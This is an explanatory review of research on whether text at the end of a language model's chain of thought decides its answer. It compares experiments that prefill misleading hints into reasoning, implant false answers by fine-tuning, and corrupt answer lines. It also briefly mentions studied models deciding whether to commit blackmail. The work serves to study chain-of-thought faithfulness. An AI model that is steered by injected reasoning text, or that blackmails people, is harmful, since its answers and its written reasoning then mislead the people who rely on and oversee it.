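# Recency Bias in Chain-of-Thought: Does a Conclusion at the End of the Reasoning Decide the Answer?

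## What does it mean for the end of a model's reasoning to decide its answer?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or "the chain" for short, before they answer a question. Recency bias in a chain of thought is a tendency for text near the end of the chain to influence the answer more than the same text would nearer the start. If the bias is strong, one wrong line at the end can lead to a wrong answer even after a page of correct work, and someone who checks the steps learns less about the answer than they might suppose.

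In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model called R1-Qwen-7B where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place. Option A was the mitochondrial matrix and option B was the inner mitochondrial membrane. In its chain of thought, the model places the enzymes in the matrix, wavers briefly over the space between the membranes, and settles on A, which is correct. Suppose an experimenter adds the sentence "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B" to that chain, either at the start, before any biology, or at the end, after the conclusion. If the model answers A in the first case and B in the second, the sentence's position must explain the difference, since the wording is the same.

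A hint is an inserted sentence of this kind that names an answer, usually a wrong one. The experimenter inserts it by prefilling, which means placing chosen text in the model's output so that the model continues as if it had written the text itself. Wang and colleagues first let each model write its chain and its answer. They then added a hint that named a different answer, prefilled the altered chain and ran the model again. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly the first time, so a wrong answer afterwards could not simply reflect ignorance of the subject. They measured the hint-following rate, which is the share of trials in which the final answer is the one the hint names. This is a stricter measure than a fall in accuracy, because a model that switches from the correct answer A to C when the hint names B has become less accurate without following the hint.

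Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, separates the writing of the reasoning from the answer readout, the step in which the model turns a completed chain into an answer. This step can change the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) documents cases in which Qwen3-32B reached the correct option in its chain and then gave a wrong one, under pressure from a user who had suggested a wrong letter. In 84% of those cases, the correct letter was still the most probable next token immediately after the chain, so the error arose somewhere between the end of the reasoning and the printed answer.

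The position of a conclusion can matter only if a model's reasoning affects its answer, which it generally does. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests where each model's response almost always contained a certain item. Hints injected into the reasoning cut the share of responses with that item by 73 to 92 percentage points. How much this effect depends on where the text is inserted remains an open question.

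### Why the last lines are the natural suspect

The Krebs chain ends by naming option A. Wang and colleagues note that chains typically end with their conclusions, whether or not the chains have been tampered with. Standard test sets follow the same convention. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that the worked solutions in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems, typically end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". An answer line is a sentence in the chain that states the final answer outright.

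In ordinary text, the conclusion comes at the end, so an experimenter who garbles the last third of a chain and sees accuracy fall cannot tell whether the model depended on that text because it came late or because it contained the conclusion. Separating these explanations takes care. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used another model, GPT-5, to cut each chain before its formal answer and before any earlier comment that gave the verdict away, such as a remark that something "is implausible because". The remaining text implied an answer without stating one.

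Moving the hint in the Krebs example has the same problem. The chain still ends on the model's own choice of A when the hint is at the top, but it ends on B when the hint is at the bottom, so the move changes both how late the hint appears and which answer comes last. Wang and colleagues have compared start and end hints directly, but that kind of comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

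A position effect is a change in the answer caused by moving the same text to another place in the chain of thought. A content effect is a change caused by rewording the text without moving it. Recency bias is a position effect in which the same text influences the answer more when it appears later. In a primacy effect, the text has more influence near the start.

Even with those definitions, people use "recency bias" for three different claims.

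1. Plain recency: late text weighs more, whatever it says. A closing remark about the space between the membranes would pull on the answer more than the same remark at the top, although it names no option. In the simplest version the pull grows smoothly as the text moves down the chain.
2. Late statement: a statement of the answer weighs more when it comes late, and other kinds of text need not gain anything. "The answer is B" would do more at the bottom than at the top, and it would keep some of that advantage with a sentence or two of biology after it.
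3. Slot copying: the model copies whatever stands in the answer slot, the place just before the final answer where a conclusion normally goes. Here lateness in itself has no force. If "The answer is B" stands one sentence from the end and the last sentence is "The answer is A", the model answers A. The sentence about B is almost as late as it was, but it no longer occupies the slot.

All three claims predict that a hint at the bottom will affect the answer more than a hint at the top, so distinguishing them requires varying something other than position. Liu, for example, kept a wrong number in the same final position and changed only the words around it, from "the answer is X" to "Note: X". Plain recency predicts little difference between the two wordings. A large difference would have to be a content effect, since the position is the same in both.

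### Fixed chains and continued chains

Experiments also differ in what the model may do after the insertion. In a fixed-chain test the experimenter supplies the whole chain and the model only gives the answer. In a continued-chain test the model may go on reasoning after the inserted text. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages, and their formula makes it easier to see why this matters. For a question $Q$, reasoning $R$ and answer $A$,

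$$P(A,R\mid Q)=P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid Q,R).$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this particular reasoning. The second is the readout. Now let $R_1$ be the reasoning before a hint $h$, and $R_2$ the reasoning after it. In a fixed chain $R_2$ is already on the page, and the hint can act only through the readout:

$$P(A\mid Q,R_1,h,R_2).$$

In a continued chain the model writes $R_2$ itself, so the probability of the answer is a sum over everything it might write:

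$$\sum_{R_2}P(R_2\mid Q,R_1,h)\,P(A\mid Q,R_1,h,R_2).$$

The hint now appears in both factors. When it is placed at the top of the fixed Krebs chain, the model wrote the biology below it before the hint was added, and none of that biology supports B. When it is placed at the top of a continued chain, the model can go on to argue for the inner membrane and reach B in its own words. An early hint that works in a continued chain therefore doesn't prove that early text has a strong effect at the readout, because the hint may have changed the answer by changing the ending.

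There is good evidence that earlier parts of a chain influence what comes after them. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied chains that models had written after seeing a hint in the question. The researchers transplanted progressively longer openings of those chains onto the same question without the hint and let the model finish each one. Across 40 problems from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the openings got longer, with no single sentence causing a jump. The hint also seems to have made models reconsider less, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when they had seen one. Wan and colleagues, who worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, likewise observed that a sentence explicitly stating a conclusion in the middle of a chain strongly influences the reasoning after it.

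Continued reasoning can also remove a hint's effect. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, chose 90 points in the chains of thought of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at which it already held the correct answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a hint toward a wrong answer, W: "Wait, I made an error earlier. Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be W". When they forced the model to answer immediately, its answer matched the hint in 64.4% of cases. When they let it continue reasoning, only 5.0% of the continuations ended with W, and 93.6% ended with the correct answer, compared with 94.4% without any hint.

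The same hint thus strongly affects the answer when the model must answer at once, but barely affects it when the model can keep reasoning. This could be recency bias, because the hint is the last thing in the chain only when the model answers at once. It could equally be self-correction, because a model that keeps reasoning can redo the work and write a new conclusion. Continuing the chain both moves the hint away from the end and lets the model correct itself, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. They do show that a hint-following rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

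Both kinds of test go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut chains short after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately, which is a fixed-chain test. In a separate experiment, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the tasks, and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. These tests were not designed to isolate the effect of position. One sample chain ends with "The correct answer is choice (D)", and cutting that sentence removes both the latest text and the conclusion.

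The low figures on some tasks point to a problem with the fixed-chain design. A model that can answer from the question alone may be unaffected by a corrupted chain because it doesn't need the chain. Garcia therefore asks for a question-only control, which measures the model's accuracy when it sees the question and no chain. It makes sense to ask which part of the chain decides the answer only on tasks where the chain clearly raises accuracy above that level.

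### Why findings about long prompts do not settle it

The expectation that later text outweighs earlier text comes partly from research on long prompts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was often highest when the passage was at the beginning or end, and lower when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20% in the worst arrangements, and with 20 or 30 passages it could fall below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

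That is a clear position effect, but on a different task, in which the model has to find one relevant passage among irrelevant ones supplied in the prompt. In a chain of thought, the steps depend on one another, and a late step often carries forward the result of earlier ones, so the model may no longer need the early text. A hint also contradicts the text around it, whereas the passage with the answer only had to be distinguished from irrelevant text. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, note that the long-prompt work is about retrieving information, and they treat it as an open question whether long chains show similar biases.

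The long-prompt pattern also varies. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favour the most recent material, with the middle often doing better than the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that as the relevant input fills more of the model's context window, the maximum text it can take in, the advantage of the beginning shrinks while the advantage of the end stays stable. The chains that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences, so results about nearly full context windows don't show what happens in reasoning that short.

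A model can also prefer an answer option because of where it appears in the list of choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this bias with and without a chain of thought. It is separate from any effect of where a conclusion appears in the reasoning.

### The kinds of model in the experiments

Most of the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) anyone can download. Nearly all of these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some are ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and will reason step by step when prompted. Others are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain before every answer, often backtracking and checking earlier steps. Reasoning models usually separate the chain from the answer with a pair of markers, which gives the experimenter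 a clear place to prefill.

Developers produce reasoning models in two main ways. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate chains written by a stronger one. R1-Qwen-7B, the model in the Krebs example, is a Qwen model trained this way on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When Wang and colleagues trained models this way, a correct final answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and a response with no recognisable answer lost half a point. Such a reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that recalls the right option from memory and writes an unrelated chain before it scores the same as one that works the answer out.

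## Does a hint at the end sway the answer more than the same hint at the start?

Wang and colleagues studied whether a reasoning model gets its answer from its chain of thought or recalls it from memory. To measure the chain's influence, they added a misleading hint to it. In the main experiment the hint always came last, so models may have followed it because of its position. To check this, Wang and colleagues moved the hint to the beginning of the chain in an appendix experiment and measured how much of its effect remained.

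Take a question $x$ for which the model wrote a chain $z$ and gave the correct answer $y$. In the main experiment the hint $c$ followed the whole chain, so the model's second run started from the text

$$x\,\|\,z\,\|\,c,$$

where $\|$ means that one piece of text follows another. A text search picked out the new answer, $y'$, and GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs in which the search found nothing.

Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so every hint is wrong, and most also contradict the chain. Each model has its own set of questions, because different models fail on different ones. Comparing two hint positions for one model is therefore cleaner than comparing two models.

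Wang and colleagues ran the position test on four models. The last column is simple subtraction.

| Model | Hint at start | Hint at end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.602 | 0.665 | +0.063 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.634 | 0.698 | +0.064 |
| Phi4-mini | 0.431 | 0.441 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.233 | 0.253 | +0.020 |

They conclude that the rate "appears insensitive to the hint's position". This is fair as a statement about size. Moving the hint changes the rate by 1 to 6 percentage points, whereas replacing R1-Qwen-7B with Qwen3-8B changes it by at least 40 points at either position. For every model, the early hint succeeds more than 90% as often as the late hint.

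The figures don't establish that position makes no difference at all, which "insensitive" could also mean. In all four models, the hint swayed the answer more at the end. The gap is about 6 points for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 1 or 2 points for the other two, which Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning. Two models of each kind are too few to attribute the larger gap to the training method, and hint-following also varies with model size and subject.

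### Could chance explain the gaps?

If position had no effect, each model would be equally likely to favour the start or the end, and the probability that all four would agree, in either direction, would be $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$. That is weak evidence of a recency bias, though it is the strongest result this test can give with four models. Six models in agreement would have given 0.031, and Wang and colleagues used eleven in their main experiment. The calculation also probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the models as independent when two of them learned from the same teacher.

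The size of each gap carries more information than its direction, provided the number of questions is known. Wang and colleagues give no sample size for this test, no confidence intervals, and no indication of which dataset they used. It is still possible to work out how many questions each gap would need. Let $p_s$ and $p_e$ be the rates with the hint at the start and at the end, and suppose that the two conditions use independent samples of $n$ questions each. The observed gap reaches the conventional threshold of $p=0.05$ when

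$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_s(1-p_s)+p_e(1-p_e)\,]}{(p_e-p_s)^2}.$$

For R1-Llama-8B this is $3.84\times0.462/0.00397$, or about 450 questions per position, and for R1-Qwen-7B it is about 415. The gaps for Qwen3-8B and Phi4-mini are smaller, so they require about 3,500 and nearly 19,000. At these sizes the observed gaps would only just reach the threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the same size would require roughly twice as many questions.

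Other parts of the paper suggest that a plausible range for the missing number is 400 to 2,000. In the main experiment, each subject field of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied about 2,000 questions before the filter for correct answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 400 for a different check that used questions without answer options. If the position test had 400 questions per position, the 95% confidence interval for the R1-Llama-8B gap would run from just below zero to about 13 points, which is compatible with no effect and also with one twice as large as the observed gap. With 2,000 questions, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points, which excludes zero. For the distilled models, a claim of no effect is therefore unproven if the test had 400 questions per position and probably false if it had 2,000. The Qwen3-8B result would be inconclusive even with 2,000 questions, since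 its interval would run from about −1 to 5 points.

These intervals may be too wide. Wang and colleagues presumably used the same questions at both positions, which allows a more sensitive test based only on the questions where moving the hint changes the outcome. If the late hint succeeded on every question where the early hint did, the R1-Llama-8B gap would be significant with only about 95 questions, because 6 changes all in the same direction have a two-sided probability of 0.031. If success at one position were unrelated to success at the other, about 450 questions would again be needed. A count of the questions that changed in each direction would be enough to run the test.

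Testing a hint only at the start and end also doesn't show how its influence varies in between. *Lost in the Middle* found that accuracy on long prompts was often high when the relevant information was at either end and lower when it was in the middle. If a hint's influence followed the same pattern, it would sway the answer about equally often at the start and end of a chain, even though its position mattered a good deal.

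### What comes after the early hint?

The statistical analysis is valid only if the early and late conditions differ in nothing but where the hint appears. Whether they do depends on what follows the early hint and whether the model is allowed to keep reasoning after the late one.

Wang and colleagues give a formula only for the late hint, $x\,\|\,z\,\|\,c$. The natural counterpart for the early hint is $x\,\|\,c\,\|\,z$, which puts the hint before the original chain. But they also say that they prefill the altered chain and then rerun "the reasoning process", so the model might have received only the question and the early hint, $x\,\|\,c$, and written a new chain after it.

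For the late hint, their notation points towards a fixed chain. When a model $\mathcal{M}$ writes both reasoning and an answer, they show both in the output, as in $\mathcal{M}(x)=z\,\|\,y$. For the run with the hint they show only the answer:

$$\mathcal{M}(x\,\|\,z\,\|\,c)=y'.$$

They also describe the prefilled chain as delimited by the markers that separate thinking from answering, which suggests that the closing marker was already in place. The phrase about rerunning the reasoning suggests that it wasn't. The published description doesn't settle either detail, and the meaning of the table depends on both.

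Suppose first that both chains were fixed and that the original chain came after the early hint. R1-Llama-8B then received a sentence in favour of B, followed by a whole chain of its own reasoning that normally ended on A, and it still answered B 60.2% of the time. Slot copying could not explain this, because the last answer named was usually A. The late hint in this design is both more recent than the early one and the last statement of an answer. Together these two advantages add only 1 to 6 points, so neither can have much effect unless they work against each other. The result would be strong evidence that the hint's content matters far more than its position.

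That result would also be surprising given the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a hint lost almost all its effect when more reasoning followed it. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues used a smaller model, mathematics problems and a hint phrased as the model's own correction, and the text after their hint was written with the hint already in view. Still, it is unusual for a hint to keep nine tenths of its effect when an entire opposing chain follows it, so the fixed-chain reading needs checking before anyone builds on it.

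If the model wrote a new chain after the early hint, the hint could have worked by changing how that chain ended. The last answer named would then often be B in both conditions, so the near-equal rates would be compatible with a strong recency bias at the readout.

The late hint has a similar problem if the model could continue after it and correct itself. The rate of 0.665 would then reflect the hint's effect minus any corrections, and the effect on an immediate answer could be considerably larger. The small gap in the table would then understate how much more a late hint sways the answer than an early one.

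Wang and colleagues also don't specify how they worded the hint in the position test. In the text, they give the example of a reliable expert who suggests an option. On their conference poster, they illustrate the same manipulation with a plain answer line, "The correct answer is (C)", inserted in a chain that settles on D. An expert's opinion makes sense before any reasoning, and a model that defers to experts could do so whether the hint comes at the start or the end. An answer line is an odder way to open a chain because no reasoning precedes it, so moving it might have a different effect from moving an expert's suggestion.

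The most natural reading is that the original chain comes after the early hint and that the chain is fixed in both conditions. On that reading, the test supports at most a small advantage for placing the hint at the end, though the other readings allow a large one.

### A memorised answer against the hint

Wang and colleagues also give arguments, independent of the table, for disregarding the hint's position. One is that they were comparing the chain with memory, so recency does not confound the comparison. This is partly right, since a hint that succeeds only because it comes last still acts through the chain. But its success is a poor measure of *reasoning*. A model that abandons a page of sound biology because of one unsupported sentence has responded to text in its chain while ignoring the reasoning there.

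Their other argument comes from an experiment that set the hint against a false memory. For each question, they took the wrong answer that the original model scored highest and fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) to associate the question with that answer. When the tuned model had to answer immediately, with no chain, it gave the implanted answer on 87.5% to 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject or test set. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects hardly changed, going from 71.3% to 71.6% with a chain.

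After this treatment, R1-Qwen-7B answered that the Krebs cycle takes place in the intermembrane space (option D), which is false. Its reasoning also supported D, after going back and forth between the matrix and the intermembrane space. So when a tuned model writes its own reasoning, the memory can affect both the conclusion of the chain and the answer that follows.

In the combined experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the tuned model a chain with the hint at the end. If the hint named B on the Krebs question, the model could answer A from the original reasoning, B from the last line or D from memory. The models didn't always copy the last answer named, which would have meant choosing B every time. These are the rates Wang and colleagues report for models without further reasoning training.

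| Model | Questions | Followed the hint | Gave the implanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | Multiple-choice | 0.378 | 0.381 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Multiple-choice | 0.762 | 0.059 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Free-form | 0.458 | 0.181 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Free-form | 0.121 | 0.552 |
| Phi4-mini | Free-form | 0.345 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3-8B | Free-form | 0.277 | 0.093 |

The hint is ahead in four of the six rows, and R1-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions is nearly a tie, although Wang and colleagues describe memory as often overriding the hint. Memory clearly wins only for R1-Qwen-7B on free-form questions, yet the same model followed the hint 76.2% of the time on multiple-choice questions. On the free-form set, the implanted answer appeared in 55.2% of trials with a competing hint but in only 29.2% without one, whereas a competing hint would be expected to make it less common. Without a hint, the tuned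 model writes its own chain and may reason its way past the false memory, which could explain the gap, but this row is still weak evidence.

Every model gave the implanted answer in some trials where the inserted text ended on something else. Even if these trials were a minority, they show that the last line of that text doesn't settle the answer by itself. Whether the same is true of the last line of the whole chain depends on whether the chain was fixed. If the tuned model could continue after the hint, it might have reasoned its way to D, as it did on the Krebs question, and its answer would then have matched its final conclusion.

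However, the experiment does not measure a position effect, because the hint was always at the end. R1-Llama-8B followed the hint against memory in 45.8% of free-form trials, but the experiment does not show whether that rate would differ with the hint at the start. Running the tuned models again with the hint first would have allowed that comparison.

The trials in which hint and memory agreed support Wang and colleagues' case more strongly. On the free-form questions, a late hint succeeded in 56.3% of trials for R1-Llama-8B when used alone, and in 65.2% when the implanted answer matched the hint. The rates for the other three models rose by 8 to 16 points. Changing the model's memory without moving the hint therefore affected the rate more than moving the hint did in the position test. The comparison is rough, because the agreeing trials include some answers that memory would have produced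 without any hint, and the position test may have used different questions.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the two answers through the chain, this time with a false memory and no hint. They supplied the tuned model's reasoning one step at a time and checked after each step how strongly the model favoured each option. In the examples they present where reasoning prevailed, the implanted answer started with a high score and then declined, while the original answer overtook it. Where memory prevailed, the implanted answer stayed ahead throughout. This kind of false memory is available before the chain begins, so the cases where it overrides a late hint show how the chain competes with something outside it, not how one part of the chain competes with another.

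## How can the effect of position be separated from the effect of content?

Moving a hint from the top of a chain to the bottom changes its distance from the answer, whether it agrees with the text before it, whether any reasoning comes after it, and whether it fills the answer slot. Wang and colleagues let all four change together, so the small gaps they found between hints at the start and hints at the end could combine several effects, some of which may have cancelled out. Plain recency concerns only distance, so testing it requires holding the other three constant, each with a different control.

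### What changes when a hint moves

In the Krebs cycle chain, a hint at the top might be several hundred tokens from the answer, and a hint at the bottom only a few. An experimenter can vary the distance alone by leaving the hint in place and adding text after it that carries no information about the answer. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) used a similar control on a different task, in which models received an image and a written description that contradicted it. The models relied more on the image when it came last. Adding 64 or 256 uninformative tokens between the two sources strengthened the effect of their order in five combinations of model and test set and weakened it in one. The extra tokens moved only the earlier source further from the answer, so most of these results fit plain recency.

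Whether the hint agrees with the reasoning before it is harder to control. If the model argues for A, a hint for B contradicts that conclusion when it comes at the end of the chain, but at the start there is no reasoning for it to contradict. The experimenter can cut the chain before it reaches a conclusion, so that the hint never follows one, or add trials in which the hint names A and agrees with the reasoning wherever it appears.

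Even then, a sentence may fit better in one position than in another. *Thought Branches* compared ways of replacing sentences in the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences borrowed from other models or contexts had effects close to zero, while sentences that the same model had generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. The borrowed sentences often read as out of place, and the models ignored them or soon overrode them. To make a hint fit better, an experimenter could have the model generate many next sentences at each position and choose one that favours B. But the wording would then differ between positions, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of position.

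The simplest way to control the reasoning after a hint is to supply it, as in a fixed chain. In a continued chain, the experimenter can only compare cases with a similar amount of reasoning left, which creates other problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led Gemma-2-9B-IT to the correct answer, inserted a mistake 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 33.5% of trials with an early mistake, 27.4% with a middle one and 22.5% with a late one. But an early mistake also leaves more steps to write, and the error rate rose from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more.

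When Jia and Mu looked only at cases with three or four steps left after the mistake, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, and the steady decline disappeared. They attribute the 30.6% mainly to hard reasoning tasks, which had a high error rate in that group. The group also mixes chains of different lengths. Three or four steps make up three quarters of a chain with about five steps, but only one quarter of a chain with 12 to 16. Cases matched on the number of steps after the mistake therefore differ in the number before it. The design also can't test recency at the readout, because the mistake is always the last thing in the chain when the model resumes.

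The experimenter can separate the effect of lateness from that of the answer slot by putting the same closing sentence after the hint in every condition. In the Krebs chain, this could be a remark that the cycle supplies the cell with energy. Most of the hint's effect should then vanish if the model copies its answer from the slot, but some should remain if lateness itself matters.

The request for the answer should also stay the same. Lanham and colleagues asked for it in a new conversational turn, which Jia and Mu avoid because it lets the model work the problem out again from the question. A different request can even reverse the direction of a position effect. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models read a chain and judged whether an answer was correct. Under one condition, Qwen3-8B showed a primacy effect, as false content at the start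 of the chain cut its pass rate to 61.0%, while the same content at the end left it at 86.0%.

### Swapping two hints

A counterbalanced design puts two hints in each chain and then swaps their positions. Suppose an experimenter has 100 questions like the one about the Krebs cycle, all with the correct answer A. In one hint an expert suggests B, and in the other an expert suggests C. The experimenter runs every question with one hint before the reasoning and the other after it, then runs them all again with the hints swapped.

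| Order of the hints (invented numbers) | Answered B | Answered C | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first, C last | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| C first, B last | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The model follows the late hint 50 times in one order and 40 in the other, an average of 45. It follows the early hint 20 and 30 times in the same two orders, an average of 25. The position effect is therefore 45 − 25 = 20 points. Averaging by option instead gives 40 for C and 30 for B, so C has a content advantage of 10 points, perhaps because it is the more plausible mistake.

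Either order alone would mislead. With B first and C last, the late hint leads by 30 points, and the experimenter might attribute all 30 to recency. With the order reversed, it leads by only 10. If $p$ is the position effect and $c$ is the content advantage of C, the two leads are

$$50-20=p+c,\qquad 40-30=p-c.$$

Half their sum is $p=20$, and half their difference is $c=10$.

The table also shows that position matters equally for both hints. Moving to the end raises B from 20 to 40 and C from 30 to 50, a gain of 20 for each. If C had gained 40 and B nothing, the average gain would still be 20, but it would describe neither hint. The other answers, which include the correct one, stay at 30 in both orders. A change there would mean that the order of the hints also affected how often the model ignored both of them.

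Swapping the hints keeps the length and wording of the chain the same, but the last hint is still both the most recent text and in the position where the answer is expected. Adding the same neutral sentence after it in both orders would help separate these two effects. Results from two hints also reveal only so much about the effect of one, because a reader may take the second hint as a correction of the first, and a single hint at the end gives no such signal.

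Counterbalanced tests outside chains of thought have found effects in both directions. When *Same evidence, different judgments* removed the image and swapped a correct text with a conflicting one, the effects ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points across six combinations. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured the effect of order on the model Gemma 4 under ten conditions with different wording. It reports a "half-effect", half the difference between the two orders. In the invented example, where C's lead over B is 30 in one order and −10 in the other, the half-effect is again 20. Gemma 4 favoured the earlier material, but the size of the effect varied about fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 on a logarithmic scale, as the headings and verbal cues changed. The size of a position effect measured with one wording may therefore be a poor guide to its size with another.

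### Removing the answer line

Garcia's main experiment keeps the position of the damage constant and changes what the text there contains. The chains are worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each ending with an answer line. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or last part of each chain by making its arithmetic or logic wrong while keeping the grammar intact, then asked Qwen 2.5-3B for the answer. Garcia repeated the test on chains without the answer line. These are the model's accuracies.

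| Part corrupted | Chain with answer line | Answer line removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third of the reasoning causes a 76-point drop when that third contains an answer line and a 4-point drop when it doesn't. The corruption is equally late in both versions, so the difference comes from content. Without the answer line, the last third matters slightly less than the middle, which is evidence against plain recency. The result is compatible with both the late-statement and slot-copying explanations, since a stated answer has special weight in each.

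Garcia gives inconsistent sample sizes for this test. Garcia says in one passage that both versions use the same 100 problems, but refers in another to 300 matched pairs. The tables give 100 for the original chains and 300 for those without the line. The counts for the chains without the line support 300. Corruption turned 18 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct, a net loss of 12, which is 4 points out of 300 but would be 12 points out of 100.

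The contrast is too large for this to matter much. The 95% confidence intervals run from 67 to 84 points for the original chains and from about 1 to 7 for the others. The headline 19-fold reduction is less certain because its denominator is small and imprecise. Using the two ends of the second interval would give a reduction of about 11-fold to 95-fold. Garcia also quotes *p* = 0.022 alongside the reduction, but that value comes from a test of whether the remaining 4-point loss differs from zero, not whether the two kinds of chain differ.

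The same pattern appears on other tasks. On 100 competition mathematics problems, corrupting the last part of the chain lowered a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 63 points when the chain ended by stating the answer, and by 3 points when it didn't. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 82% with intact chains. Its accuracy fell to 29% when the last step, which stated the answer, was corrupted, but was 83% when the step before it was corrupted. Because the two steps are adjacent, a smooth increase in influence towards the end of the chain can't explain the difference.

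Removing a step also removes its content, so removal can't isolate the effect of position when the model needs that content to answer. On the commonsense questions, deleting the last step cut accuracy to 35%, which suggests that the remaining steps often didn't give the model enough to find the answer. On the GSM8K problems, the last calculation usually contains the number that the answer line repeats, and Qwen 2.5-3B lost only 1 point without the answer line.

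### Moving the answer line

Removing a line can't show whether it would have affected the answer in another position, so Garcia moved a wrong answer from the last step of the chain to a header labelled "Context:". Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of 100 trials when it was the last step, and in 2% when it was in the header. Accuracy was 94% with the wrong answer in the header, about the same as the 93% with a correct answer there.

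Garcia interprets this result in two incompatible ways, as confirmation of a substantial position effect in one passage and as evidence that content matters and position doesn't in another. The test doesn't clearly support either interpretation, because the header comes before the question and outside the chain. The model might ignore the number just because it is presented as background rather than as a conclusion the model appears to have reached. Moving the wrong answer to the header also changes the chain's ending, which is then a correct calculation.

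An appendix reports a closer comparison, in which the answer line stays inside the chain. Garcia placed correct and wrong versions of the line at the start, middle or end of 500 GSM8K chains. The appendix doesn't name the model.

| Position of the answer line | Accuracy with a correct line | Followed a wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15% | 5% |
| Middle | 53% | 1% |
| End | 94% | 39% |

The model follows the same wrong answer 34 percentage points more often when it comes at the end of the reasoning than at the start. This position effect is in the direction of recency and several times larger than any that Wang and colleagues found. But the rate is lower in the middle than at the start, which again counts against the simplest form of plain recency. Late statement and slot copying both remain possible explanations, because the wrong answer at the end is also the last line of the reasoning.

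In the column for correct lines, however, accuracy was only 15% when the answer line came at the start and the reasoning stayed in place. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% in the removal test with no answer line. Unless the unnamed model is much weaker, moving the line must have disrupted the chain in some other way. The 5% rate at the start could therefore mean that the model followed the reasoning over the early line, or that it gave some third answer. Counting other answers, as in the counterbalanced design, would distinguish the two.

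In a check on 100 of these problems, Garcia replaced the wrong line at the end with a sentence saying that the computation confirms the reasoning. The model had followed the wrong line in 32% of trials, but after the replacement it never gave that wrong answer. Garcia concludes that the effect comes from the line's content and not from its position or recency. But a rate near zero was almost certain, because a model has little reason to produce a particular wrong number that its chain never mentions. The check shows that the wrong answer must be stated to have an effect, and the comparison across positions suggests that it must also be stated late. The effect seems to depend on content and position together, so the data don't support attributing it to either one alone.

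Wang and colleagues found that R1-Llama-8B followed an early hint 60.2% of the time, while the rate for Garcia's early answer line was 5%. The studies differ in task, model and possibly the wording of the hint, and any of these might contribute to the difference in rates. That difference would also make more sense if Wang and colleagues let their models write a new chain after the early hint, since Garcia's chains were already complete.

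### Fillers change the answer too

Several of these controls depend on a filler, an irrelevant sentence that takes up space. In one version of the removal test, Garcia replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave the negative of the correct number, such as −260 instead of 260, in 94 of 100 trials. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from a different family, did so in 58. Corrupting the last part of the chain raised the 7B model's accuracy from 6% to 16% because it removed the filler.

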